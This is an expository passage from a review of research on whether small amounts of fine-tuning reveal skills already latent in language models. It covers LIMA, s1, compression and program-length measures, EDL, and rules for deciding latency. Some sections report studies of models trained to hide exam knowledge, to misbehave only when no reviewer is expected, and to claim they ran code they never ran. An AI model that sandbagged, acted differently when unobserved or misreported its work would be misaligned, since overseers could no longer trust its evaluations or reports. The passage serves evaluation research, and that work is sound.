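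The closest thing to a language model known to lack a capability is one whose pretraining text left out the subject. For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a series of models only on English text from before 1931, which contains no computer code. They put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples, asked for new ones, and allowed 100 attempts at each of HumanEval's problems. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web. Every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In the correct answer they show, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting letters, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

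This is close to a true negative, with some reservations. Levine and colleagues prompted the models rather than fine-tuning them, and fine-tuning might have got further. Some later text also got past their filter, since one model had information about the United Nations. And the models slowly improved at Python with size, so a much larger one might learn useful programming from a handful of examples without having seen any code in pretraining, which would give an evaluator a false positive.

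*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives a firmer negative result. The researchers pretrained models on text with one sensitive scientific subject filtered out, and the models scored poorly on a test of that subject. To rule out unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions as the cause, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 98,764 documents in that format, also without the sensitive material. The scores barely changed. Practice with the format did not make up for the missing knowledge, as the SAH would predict. Because the fine-tuning documents left out the subject, the experiment can't show how many examples about it would have been enough to teach it.

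Facts are easy to teach one at a time, as with the 100 recent news events that Raghavendra and colleagues added to Llama 3 8B. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) suggests that the speed of learning may be a better sign of latent knowledge than the final score. Models fine-tuned on pairs of medical terms and their catalogue codes learned a pair much faster if they had already partly encoded it. Terms that rarely occur in pretraining text were the hardest to add. The same term could be latent in one model and unknown to another, so a threshold set on one model may not work for another.

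### Facts that are stored but out of reach

A model can also hold knowledge in its weights that no fine-tuning set, however large, will bring out. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They pretrained small language models on only these biographies until the models could reproduce them almost perfectly.

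Next they fine-tuned the models on about 300,000 question-and-answer pairs about half of the people, with questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" The models learned all of these. When asked the same questions about the other half, whose biographies they had also memorised, they answered 9.7% correctly. Much of that came from birth dates, where they scored 33% because the date always came straight after the name in the biographies. A model more than five times as large, pretrained with 1,350 passes over the text, did no better, and neither did any of the fine-tuning settings the researchers tried.

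Allen-Zhu and Li then changed only the pretraining text, using five versions of each biography that gave the same facts in different words and sentence order. Accuracy on the half held out of fine-tuning rose from 9.7% to 96.6%.

To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to predict facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When each person had one biography, the classifier predicted the employer correctly only 2% of the time just after the person's name, but nearly always just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "born on this date, studied at that university, therefore worked for this company", so a question that gives only the person's name lacks the details it relies on. When each person had five varied versions of their biography, the classifier predicted all six facts almost perfectly straight after the person's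 name.

Two other changes to pretraining helped. Including the questions about half the people in pretraining, rather than only in fine-tuning, gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half, even with one biography per person. When only some people had several biographies, accuracy improved for the others too, perhaps because training on the people with several biographies taught the model a better way to store facts about everyone. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the same pattern appeared in later experiments with a pretrained Llama 7B, and in their own follow-up with a model of a billion weights and 20 million people.

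Whether this counts as a false negative depends on how broadly one defines the latent skill. The weights contained the facts, since the model could recite every biography. Given the opening of a biography to continue, the model would probably have produced the employer's name, so a suitable prompt could have succeeded where 300,000 examples failed. But the model could not use the facts to answer a question, so if the skill is answering questions about these people, it was absent.

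The result also limits the SAH, because later training may not make a fact usable even if the model memorised it during pretraining. Real pretraining text usually mentions well-known people and facts many times in many forms, so the problem should be worst for rare facts, which may be what an evaluator testing for specialised knowledge cares about.

### The four outcomes

Researchers chose most of these cases because they were extreme, so the table can't be used to estimate error rates for an ordinary model and dataset. Some entries are partial successes, and their place in the table depends on what score counts as having the skill. The table omits s1 and LIMO because it is unknown whether their student models already had the skill before fine-tuning.

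| | A small set of examples brought the skill out | The examples did not bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill latent** | True positive: hidden coding skill, after one good demonstration | False negative: hidden skills, after poor or hard-to-imitate demonstrations; hidden exam knowledge, after only a handful of examples; facts from single-version biographies, after 300,000 |
| **Skill absent** | False positive: reading digits, after ten computed images or, less well, 100 ordinary ones; beating a predictable opponent at tic-tac-toe; answering questions about 100 recent news events | True negative: recognising photographs, after 100 ordinary ones; writing more than trivial Python, in models trained on pre-1931 text; a subject filtered from pretraining, after 98,764 practice documents on other subjects |

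## Measuring the information in bits

Counting examples treats the ten computed images that taught a network to read digits, ten grade-school word problems and ten of s1's reasoning traces as equal, although the traces contain about fifty times as much text as the problems. Some researchers therefore measure what fine-tuning adds in bits. Unlike the number of examples, the number of bits limits how much information the model can receive, however carefully the examples were designed. If a skill takes millions of bits to describe and a model gains it from a few thousand, most of the skill must already have been in the weights.

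### Why an example is a poor unit

Under a cutoff of 1,000 examples, a thousand short arithmetic problems and the whole of s1K would count as the same amount of training. In one GSM8K problem, the model has to work out the total price of a bakery order. The problem is 45 words long, and with its answer, 694, it comes to fewer than 100 tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues count 4.7 million tokens in s1K, or 4,700 per example. Length also varies within s1K, from an average of 1,900 tokens for computer science to 5,800 for linear algebra.

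Counting tokens is better, but a thousand copies of the bakery problem contain a thousand times as many tokens as one copy and no more information. How much a text can teach a model depends on how much of it the model could already predict.

### Compressing text with a model

A model that predicts text can also compress it. If the model gives a token probability $p$, storing that token takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with a probability of 99% costs about 0.015 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 costs about 10. For a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the cost is

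$$-\log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

SFT minimises the same quantity, apart from the base of the logarithm. The loss on an example just before the model trains on it is therefore the compressed length of the example's response.

Arithmetic coding compresses text to this length. It divides the line from 0 to 1 among all the possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability under the model. It keeps the stretch for the actual first token, divides that among the possible second tokens, and so on to the end of the text. If the text has two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the final stretch is 1/8 wide, and a binary number of about three digits is enough to identify it. Anyone with the same model can divide the line in the same way and recover the text from the number.

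The compressed length of a text therefore depends on the model. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If it treated them all as equally likely, as a network with random weights roughly does, each token would take about 17 bits. With a trained model, the word "cost" at the end of the bakery problem takes almost no bits. The "204" that follows "3 × 68 =" in a worked solution takes few bits if the model can multiply and many if it can't. An example that the model already predicts well takes few bits, and training on it changes the weights very little.

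Some of the bits in a set of examples encode details irrelevant to the task, so the set's compressed length is an upper limit on how much it can teach. The name Toula, for example, might take a dozen bits and teaches nothing about arithmetic.

Donoway and colleagues explain how this applies to a whole training run by imagining that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and have agreed on a training procedure. Alice has a set of questions and answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice uses the model to compress the first answer and sends it to Bob, who decompresses it. Both then train their copies on it in the same way before going on to the next answer. At the end, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice, though she never sent any weights. Answers that the model already predicts well take few bits to send, and later answers usually take fewer bits than earlier ones because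 both copies have been trained on the earlier ones.

### LIMA and s1K in kilobytes

Suppose LIMA's base model could compress its 750,000 training tokens to an average of 1 bit each. The whole set would take 750,000 bits, and dividing by 8 gives about 94 kilobytes. At 2 bits per token it would take 188 kilobytes. The same calculation for other sets of 1,000 examples gives:

| 1,000 examples | Tokens | At 1 bit per token | At 2 bits per token |
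|---|---|---|---|
| Short word problems with bare answers | up to 100,000 | 12.5 kB | 25 kB |
| LIMA | 750,000 | 94 kB | 188 kB |
| s1K | 4,700,000 | 588 kB | 1,175 kB |

The rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate the scale. Real rates would differ between datasets and models, so s1K may not hold exactly six times as much information as LIMA. Text that a student model predicts easily, such as another model's routine algebra, would take fewer bits per token than a forum user's advice.

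Vergara-Browne and colleagues train on a set of 395,000 problems and solutions that expands GSM8K's training set. SmolLM3 can compress the whole set to about 30 million bits, or 76 bits per example. This is probably well under 1 bit per token, since the bakery question alone has 45 words. Later examples in such a set must often resemble earlier ones, so a model that learns as it goes can predict much of them. The first thousand examples would therefore take more bits each than the average.

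### The length of the shortest program

A developer could adapt a model with compressed examples, a prompt, or a few new weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put these on one scale by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length.

They define a task $T$ as a set of inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The task complexity at a target score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches it:

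$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

The program has to contain everything it needs. It can be tiny if the target score is low. On a test with four options per question, a program that always prints "B" gets about a quarter of the answers right. A program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems has to interpret English, plan the steps and calculate, so it is presumably very long.

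The complexity given a model, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also read the model's weights $\theta$ for free. The difference is the information that the weights contain about the task:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

The researchers extend Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to tasks with many inputs and to imperfect scores. They call a model $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if some program of at most $b$ bits brings it to the score $\delta$. In these terms, the SAH is the claim that many useful tasks would need a long program without a model, but a pretrained model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to them with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$.

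Both parts of that statement are necessary. A program that makes a model output the combination of a safe needs only about 20 bits beyond its basic code, but writing down the combination without the model also takes 20 bits, so the short program isn't evidence that the model contained it. Similarly, the nearest-neighbour program that compared new pictures of digits with 100 examples scored 71.5%, and its examples take 78 kilobytes before compression, at 784 pixels per image and 8 bits per pixel. Reaching about 70% takes little information even without a trained network, so a network that learns to do it from a small amount of data need not have had the skill before.

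### Three kinds of program

No algorithm can compute the exact length of the shortest program for every task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead write programs in Python and record each one's length and score. Each length is an upper bound on the length needed to reach that score, because a shorter program might do as well.

Their data programs contain compressed training examples. When one runs, it decompresses a batch of examples with the model, trains the model on them, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch, much as Bob does. It then answers the test questions with the fine-tuned model. LIMA and s1 would both be data programs.

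Adapter programs contain trained weights. The usual method, LoRA, keeps the model's own weights fixed and adds a pair of thin matrices beside a layer. For a layer with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, a rank-$r$ adapter has $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ weights. If both dimensions are 4,096, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in the layer, and takes up 16 kilobytes at 16 bits per weight. The researchers also use a variant that learns how many bits each adapter needs.

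Prompt programs contain a compressed prompt and leave the weights unchanged. The prompt includes a few worked examples and sometimes a URIAL-style explanation of the task.

The length of a program is the size of its Python script plus the data or weights it loads. The script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits, and even a script that runs the model with an empty prompt takes 2,952.

The researchers tested SmolLM3 and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. All three models were taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining, so unlike the student in s1 and LIMO, they had no post-training. The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows simple rules such as using only lowercase letters or no commas. IFEval has no training set, so the researchers had a post-trained Olmo3 model write ten answers to each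 of 15,000 prompts and kept the 37,000 distinct answers that obeyed the rules. For data programs, they tried sets that doubled in size from 8 to 32,768 examples, as well as the full training set.

### What short programs achieved

Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Running the model with an empty prompt takes 2,952 bits, so the improvement required about 1,400 more, roughly the length of one long sentence in plain text. That might be enough to tell a model to work step by step and then stop, but it is far too little to teach it English and the conventions of word problems. This is very strong evidence that Olmo3-32B could already solve most of these problems, and it is much more direct than the evidence from thousand-example datasets.

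A 151-kilobyte program, about the size of one photograph, raised the same model's score to 78.4%. It is about 275 times as long as the 545-byte program and adds 6.2 points. Its size falls between the two illustrative sizes for LIMA, 94 and 188 kilobytes, so a thousand ordinary examples contain a lot of information by this measure.

Translation gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The models needed longer programs for IFEval, where they reached their best scores with slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Even these programs are tiny compared with the pretraining text, which came to about 32 terabytes for SmolLM3 and about 24 for Olmo3-7B.

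Prompts mostly gave the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length ones, and adapters for the longest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore see the usual arguments for the SAH as complementary ways of finding short programs. Combining examples with a few trained weights that set how much each batch counts did not produce better programs. They leave open whether this is because their curve is already close to the best possible or because this combination was a poor idea.

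Experiments that change only a few weights also give small estimates. At 16 bits each, the 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights that recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning would take 160 to 1,600 bits, and a program could regenerate the random choice from a short seed. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, recovering 95% of the gain takes thousands to tens of thousands of weights. Ten thousand weights would take 20 kilobytes, which is also less than the estimate for LIMA's text.

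Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that weights can also be a wasteful way to store what fine-tuning adds. Fine-tuning on a small amount of text can change every weight in a model. Earlier researchers compressed the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model to about 1 bit per weight and presented this as a sign of how little fine-tuning contributes. For SmolLM3, that would still be 3 billion bits, about a hundred times the size of the compressed GSM8K training data.

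### Random, pretrained and post-trained models

The same experiments on a network with random weights show how much the programs can do without pretraining. The best GSM8K score was 1.1% with a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B and 67.6% with the pretrained version. This control, which the LIMA and s1 studies lacked, shows that even hundreds of thousands of examples do not teach a network to solve word problems from scratch. But a randomly initialised network also lacks English, so the result doesn't show how much the same examples would help a model that had learned English but little mathematics. Ye and colleagues' comparison of Qwen1.5 with Qwen2.5 comes closer to testing that.

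On IFEval, the random network scored 26.6%, compared with 68.5% after pretraining. Some of the benchmark's rules, such as avoiding commas, are presumably easy to satisfy with nonsensical text.

Pretraining made high scores possible, but in some cases only with long programs. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K kept rising until the program reached $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or about 6 gigabytes. That is roughly 16 bits for each of the model's 3 billion weights, so the program was presumably the entire fine-tuned model.

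This figure is almost certainly far too high as an estimate of task complexity. The researchers trained the full model on their GSM8K training set, which SmolLM3 can compress to about 4 megabytes. A program containing those 4 megabytes and the same training instructions could repeat the run and produce the same weights, and it would be less than a thousandth as long. The researchers make nearly the same argument against the method that uses 1 bit per weight. The 6 gigabytes is the length of the programs they tried, and is no reason to think that SmolLM3 lacked gigabytes of information about grade-school mathematics.

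Post-trained models got almost all the benefit from programs of up to 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. Pretrained Olmo3-7B, by contrast, needed 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training drastically reduces the information needed to reach skills that pretraining made accessible, which gives the idea of "surfacing" knowledge a measurable meaning.

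The post-trained models also scored higher than their pretrained versions did with any program. SmolLM3's best result rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Fine-tuning the whole pretrained model on 395,000 problems had not raised its GSM8K score that far, so post-training seems to have added something that the GSM8K data alone did not bring out.

This later training was also large and relevant to the tests. SmolLM3's post-training data has 37.5 billion tokens and includes questions based on GSM8K's training set and tasks based on IFEval's rules, and Olmo3's post-training also covered both tasks. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect. To separate that part from the rest, they also ran the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The pretrained versions also come from the end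 of the first training stage. SmolLM3's developers then trained it on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training began, so some of the effect attributed to post-training probably comes from that text.

### A rival definition based on the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues define "superficial" by where in the network a change takes place. A language model's many layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, $h_t$, and a final layer $W$ converts that list into a score for every possible next token:

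$$l_t = W h_t$$

They keep everything before the final layer fixed and adjust only $W$. Anything this layer can learn is superficial, because it can change which words the model prefers but not how earlier layers combine information from different parts of the text. They train the adjustment to match the post-trained model's probabilities at every position, rather than on ordinary fine-tuning examples, because outside text could add knowledge the post-trained model never had.

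For Llama 2 and its chat version, the results on grade-school mathematics were:

| Version | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Base model tuned on LIMA | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Base model with a new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 32.4% |

The new output layer closed 53% of the gap between the base and chat versions of the 7B model and 62% of the gap for the 13B model. On tests of toxic and unsafe answers, it closed the whole gap. The largest differences between base and chat models came in about the first ten tokens of a response, where the new layer removed nearly all of them, but it did less well with later tokens.

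In the bakery problem, one of their examples, the base model added 68, 80 and 55 to get 203. With the new output layer, it correctly calculated 204, 160 and 330 but added them to get 894. The chat version got the correct total, 694. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the ability to reason and combine information from context, and conclude that alignment is mostly but not entirely superficial.

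Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to limit the knowledge a model already had to what a linear layer can read. When they tried the method on Olmo3-7B, it produced programs that were longer and less accurate than their own. The output layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights, which take 262 megabytes at 16 bits each, so this "superficial" change is thousands of times as long as a program of a few kilobytes.

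A change to ten weights in a middle layer would be deep by Chen and colleagues' definition but very superficial by the one based on length. Length is the better guide to whether a skill was latent, because a short change can't add much of the skill, wherever in the network it is made. The output-layer result still gives a lower limit on how much was latent. If adjusting only the last layer recovers half of a gain in mathematics, the earlier layers of the base model must already have supported that half.

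### The search that nobody counts

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it. An adapter program contains only its trained weights, although training them took the full set of examples (395,000 problems for GSM8K). They also ran many versions of each method and kept the ones that no other version beat on both length and score.

It is reasonable to leave out the search when measuring information because, as with curation, effort counts only if its results reach the model, and a 545-byte program can't pass on more than 545 bytes of them. But the program's length is a poor guide to how easily someone could elicit the skill. Someone without the training set or the computing power might never find the short program, but could copy it instantly if given it.

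### Free libraries and a missing baseline

The lengths also depend on what counts as part of the computer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues exclude Python and all its libraries from the lengths, including the code that runs language models. They acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by hiding a whole solution in a library, and they say they did not.

A theorem in their paper guarantees that switching to a different kind of computer changes every task complexity by at most a fixed amount. That amount could easily exceed 4,358 bits, though, because the code for running a language model is much longer than that. Comparing two programs written under the same rules is therefore safer than drawing strong conclusions from the absolute length of either.

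A more serious gap is that nobody can measure $C(T_\delta)$, the complexity without a model, for a task like GSM8K, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves word problems with no pretrained weights. The information in the model about the task, $I(T_\delta;\theta)$, is therefore also unknown. Vergara-Browne and colleagues concede this, and base their version of the SAH on the complexity given a model and the assumption that the task is complex without one. That assumption is safe for word problems but less safe for a narrow skill that consists mostly of a few facts, since a short program could include all of them.

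They suggest using the quantity to help decide whether to release a model's weights. If the weights contain little information about a dangerous task, releasing them does not make the task much easier. The suggestion is sound in principle, but such decisions would require the number that is hardest to obtain.

### No agreed threshold

The formal version of the SAH requires a "relatively small" program and a "relatively high" score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose either number, so they report the whole curve and decline to say where superficial adaptation ends. This avoids the dispute over plateaus but gives evaluators no rule for deciding whether a skill is latent. They still have to choose a cutoff for program length, just as they would for the number of examples.

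### Counting only the bits that carry over

Donoway and colleagues propose a different measure, excess description length (EDL), intended to separate eliciting from teaching. It counts the bits that Alice sends and subtracts the bits that the finished model would still need for the same number of new answers:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

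Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the model's loss on the $i$-th answer just before it trains on that answer, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on a new answer. The difference is the information from the examples that helps with new questions.

Suppose the training set has 100 questions with four options each. A model that assigns equal probability to all four options needs 2 bits to encode each answer.

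| What happens in training | Bits sent | Cost of 100 new answers | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are random, and nothing carries over | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| The cost falls to 0.2 bits after three examples | 25.4 | 20 | 5.4 |
| The cost falls steadily to 0.2 bits over all 100 | 110 | 20 | 90 |

The last two models end up equally good, but the first of them needed only 5.4 bits. This suggests that it already had the skill and that the bits identified which skill the questions called for. The random answers took the most bits to send and taught nothing useful, so this measure avoids the problem of Toula's name.

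*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to real models on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. When a skill was latent, a few bits in a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a new skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits. Controlled experiments in the paper link these patterns to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

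EDL depends on the training procedure, so two learning rates can give different values for the same model and data. Learning the answer format also produces an early burst of information that can be mistaken for a skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself.

A model may also get better at prediction without giving better answers. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 traces from DeepSeek-R1 were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5B and 7B versions learned information from the traces that helped them predict held-out ones, but their problem-solving scores rose only slightly or fell.

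## Rules for deciding when fine-tuning reveals a skill

An evaluator who has to decide whether a model has a dangerous skill needs a verdict, not a curve, and the example-count cutoff is the simplest way to get one. People who use it usually give only the number of examples. Stated in full, a skill is latent if

$$\text{score}_T\big(\text{Train}_S(\theta, D)\big) \ge \delta \quad \text{for a set } D \text{ chosen by method } Q, \text{ with } |D| \le N$$

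Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D$ is the training set, $\text{Train}_S$ is fine-tuning for at most $S$ steps, and $\delta$ is the score on test $T$ that counts as having the skill. $N$, $Q$, $\delta$ and $S$ still need to be specified.

### What each blank does to the verdict

The hidden exam knowledge in Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models would count as latent if $N$ were 1,000 examples but not if it were 50.

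The verdict can depend on how the examples are chosen, even when their number stays the same. Suppose the target is 45% on AIME24. The s1 student passes after training on s1K (50.0%) but fails after training on 1,000 random questions from the same pool (36.7%). If $Q$ is left blank, the natural reading is "some set of at most $N$ examples", so the verdict depends on the best set anyone could construct. Ten specially constructed examples can teach a randomly initialised image network to read digits, so under this reading even an untrained network could pass.

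The target score matters as much as the limit on examples. Under Raghavendra and colleagues' power law, with a limit of 1,000 examples, grade-school mathematics would count as latent in Llama 3 8B if the target is 40%, but as absent if the target is 50%.

The step limit is the blank people most often forget to fill in. Training on one worked solution restored hidden skills only because researchers repeated it for many passes, and with a limit of one pass it would probably have failed. Extra passes add no information in the sense of the previous section. Once Bob has decompressed LIMA's examples, he can train on them 15 times without receiving another bit. But more steps let the model extract more of what the examples contain, so limits on $S$ and $N$ restrict different things.

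### Is any number arbitrary?

A limit of a thousand examples is arbitrary, because no distinct change happens at the thousandth. Limits on other quantities, such as the number of weights trained, have the same problem. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* fits a smooth logistic curve to the share of the performance gap that fine-tuning recovers as more weights are trained, and that curve has no natural cutoff.

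A cutoff on the number of training examples can be useful even if it is arbitrary. A voting age of 18 works tolerably well, although people don't acquire good judgement on their eighteenth birthday. An evaluator could also leave a grey area, for instance by treating a gain from ten examples as a sign that the skill was latent, a gain that takes 100,000 as a sign that training taught it, and running more tests for anything in between.

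This reply answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it assumes that the limited quantity tracks what matters. The number of examples does so only loosely, so developers can stay within a limit on examples by packing more into each one. At 100 tokens per problem, GSM8K's entire training set of 7,500 problems with bare answers would fit into 24 examples as long as Shen and colleagues' concatenated ones.

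### Other rules, and how to game them

A limit on bits closes this loophole, because joining problems together doesn't shorten their compressed text. The compressed size is the most information that the training data could have added. People can still get around the limit by putting information or effort where it isn't counted, such as in a software library or the computing budget. In the RL run on one problem, a program marked about two million attempts, which seems to supply up to two million bits, or 256 kilobytes. But a program containing the problem, its answer and a random seed could in principle repeat the whole run and do the marking itself, so a few kilobytes would be enough, however much computation it used. Donoway and colleagues also show that what a model learns about rare inputs adds proportionally little to their measure, so teaching a skill that matters in one question out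 of 10,000 would barely increase it.

Another rule is that the gain must persist with randomly chosen examples, which measures how much the selection contributed. A developer could satisfy the rule by curating the pool instead of the set, since a random draw from s1's 24,496 hard questions still contains only hard questions. Random selection also doesn't control for the responses, which a stronger model may have written. And the rule can miss a skill the model almost has, as it would have with AlexNet and the bird species.

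A stricter version uses examples unrelated to the task, as when Hewitt and colleagues trained a model on poems and then asked it general questions. If the model still improves, the content of the examples can't have supplied the skill. But it is hard to decide what counts as unrelated. The ten computed images teach digits, yet they look like noise to a person inspecting them. The rule therefore has to cover how the examples were made and what the person or program that made them knew about the task. Even when nobody has built task information into the examples, they may teach part of the skill. LIMO's mathematics traces may have taught the model to work at length, even if its knowledge of science was latent.

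### The same examples on a model without the skill

Another rule is that the same examples should fail on a weaker model, as in Ye and colleagues' test on Qwen1.5. This comparison directly estimates how likely a gain is when the skill is absent. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned it into a method for auditing models. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when the prompt suggested that nobody would review the response. They also trained matching controls that always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack elicited the bad behaviour about equally often in the misbehaving models and the controls.

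They then fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, updating a random 5% of the weights. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it faster than its control. The difference disappeared when they updated too many weights, because both models learned, and also when they updated too few, because neither did. To compare models that learn at different rates, they divided each score by the score that the same model reached with every weight free to change:

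$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p \text{ of the weights}}{\text{score after training all of them}}$$

The method can also compare behaviours within one model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. After training 5% of the weights in a small add-on adapter, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out and recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in the model. An evaluator without a suitable weaker model could use this comparison instead.

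Kane and colleagues studied behaviours that all the models were capable of, so their method has not yet been shown to work on skills. The method also requires choosing a fraction of weights, and the best fraction was 3–10% for most of the five behaviours but 10–50% for laziness. Comparisons between models are easy to manipulate through the choice of control. Almost any small dataset fails to teach a skill to a network with random weights, so using such a network as the control would make almost every skill look latent. A fair control must learn about as well as the model under test but lack the skill in question, and such models are hard to find.

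### Transfer and repeated attempts

Evaluators can also require that the skill extend well beyond the examples. This rules out the models that won at tic-tac-toe by repeating one sequence of moves. But developers can make a skill look broader than it is by using test questions that resemble the examples or that leaked into pretraining. Even if the test avoids both problems, passing it, as the image network did, shows only that the model didn't learn by rote.

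The last rule involves no training. Li and Liu count a gain as elicitation if the base model could already produce the behaviour within a stated number of attempts. In their landscape of possible behaviours, ordinary sampling easily finds those in basins, those in tails turn up only after many attempts, and those behind barriers require several unlikely steps in a row. Training that strengthens behaviours from basins or tails is elicitation.

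Such training can still produce dramatic jumps. If RL rewards answers while penalising the model for moving away from its old behaviour, the new odds between two answers $a$ and $b$ are

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the old probability, $q$ the new one, $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ the rewards, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose a wrong answer starts out 1,000 times as likely as the right one, and only the right one earns a reward of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the right answer gets about 13% of the probability the two share. With $\beta$ at 0.1 it gets 96%. Someone looking only at scores might take that for a new skill.

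An evaluator must also choose how many attempts to allow. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's reach if the chance $p$ of solving it in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.01$, 64 attempts give only a 47% chance of at least one success, and an evaluator would need about 300 attempts to raise that to 95%. Allowing more attempts also makes it more likely that a lucky guess will count as a success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that printed random numbers in that range would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of answering each question correctly, which is right at the lower threshold. Checking the working as well as the answer would exclude such a program.

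### Harding and Sharadin's conditional account

All these rules presuppose some idea of what it means to have a capability. Harding and Sharadin say a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as being directed at that task. They call producing such output "trying", without implying that models have intentions. The common view requires only that there are conditions under which the model succeeds reliably. They add the condition about trying because reliable success can be a coincidence. For example, someone who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries will sort them perfectly without being able to detect a forgery.

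One suggested test is to change the input. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its output should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to answer 57 to everything fails the test, so its correct answer doesn't count. Evaluators would run many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that weren't attempts at the task, and score the rest.

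Background conditions include the prompt and the decoding method but not the weights, so a fine-tuned model's success is only indirect evidence. On this account, URIAL's prompt and Karan and Du's sampling method are better evidence than any fine-tuning result, because they don't change the original model's weights. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the computation it takes, but they propose no limit.

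The account also separates how often a model attempts a task from how often it succeeds when it tries, which a single score combines. Harding and Sharadin argue that worked examples in a prompt mostly get a model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step raises its success rate once it does. LIMA's gain looks largely like more attempts, since a base model that answers a question with another question isn't attempting to answer it. The s1 student was already attempting AIME problems, so its gain must be mostly a higher success rate, and the account gives less reason to call that skill latent.

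Conditional accounts hold that a model has a skill if it would succeed when it tried. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised an old objection to this kind of account. A person might be able to dance if they tried, yet be unable to try, or become so nervous when trying that they flail about. Similarly, safety training might be so effective that no prompt could get a language model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin point to a repair that requires some action leading to success to be practically available, and they suggest measuring availability by the probability of the relevant text. Philosophers dispute whether the repair works for people, and applying it to models again requires deciding how small a probability is too small.

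### What evaluators and regulators require

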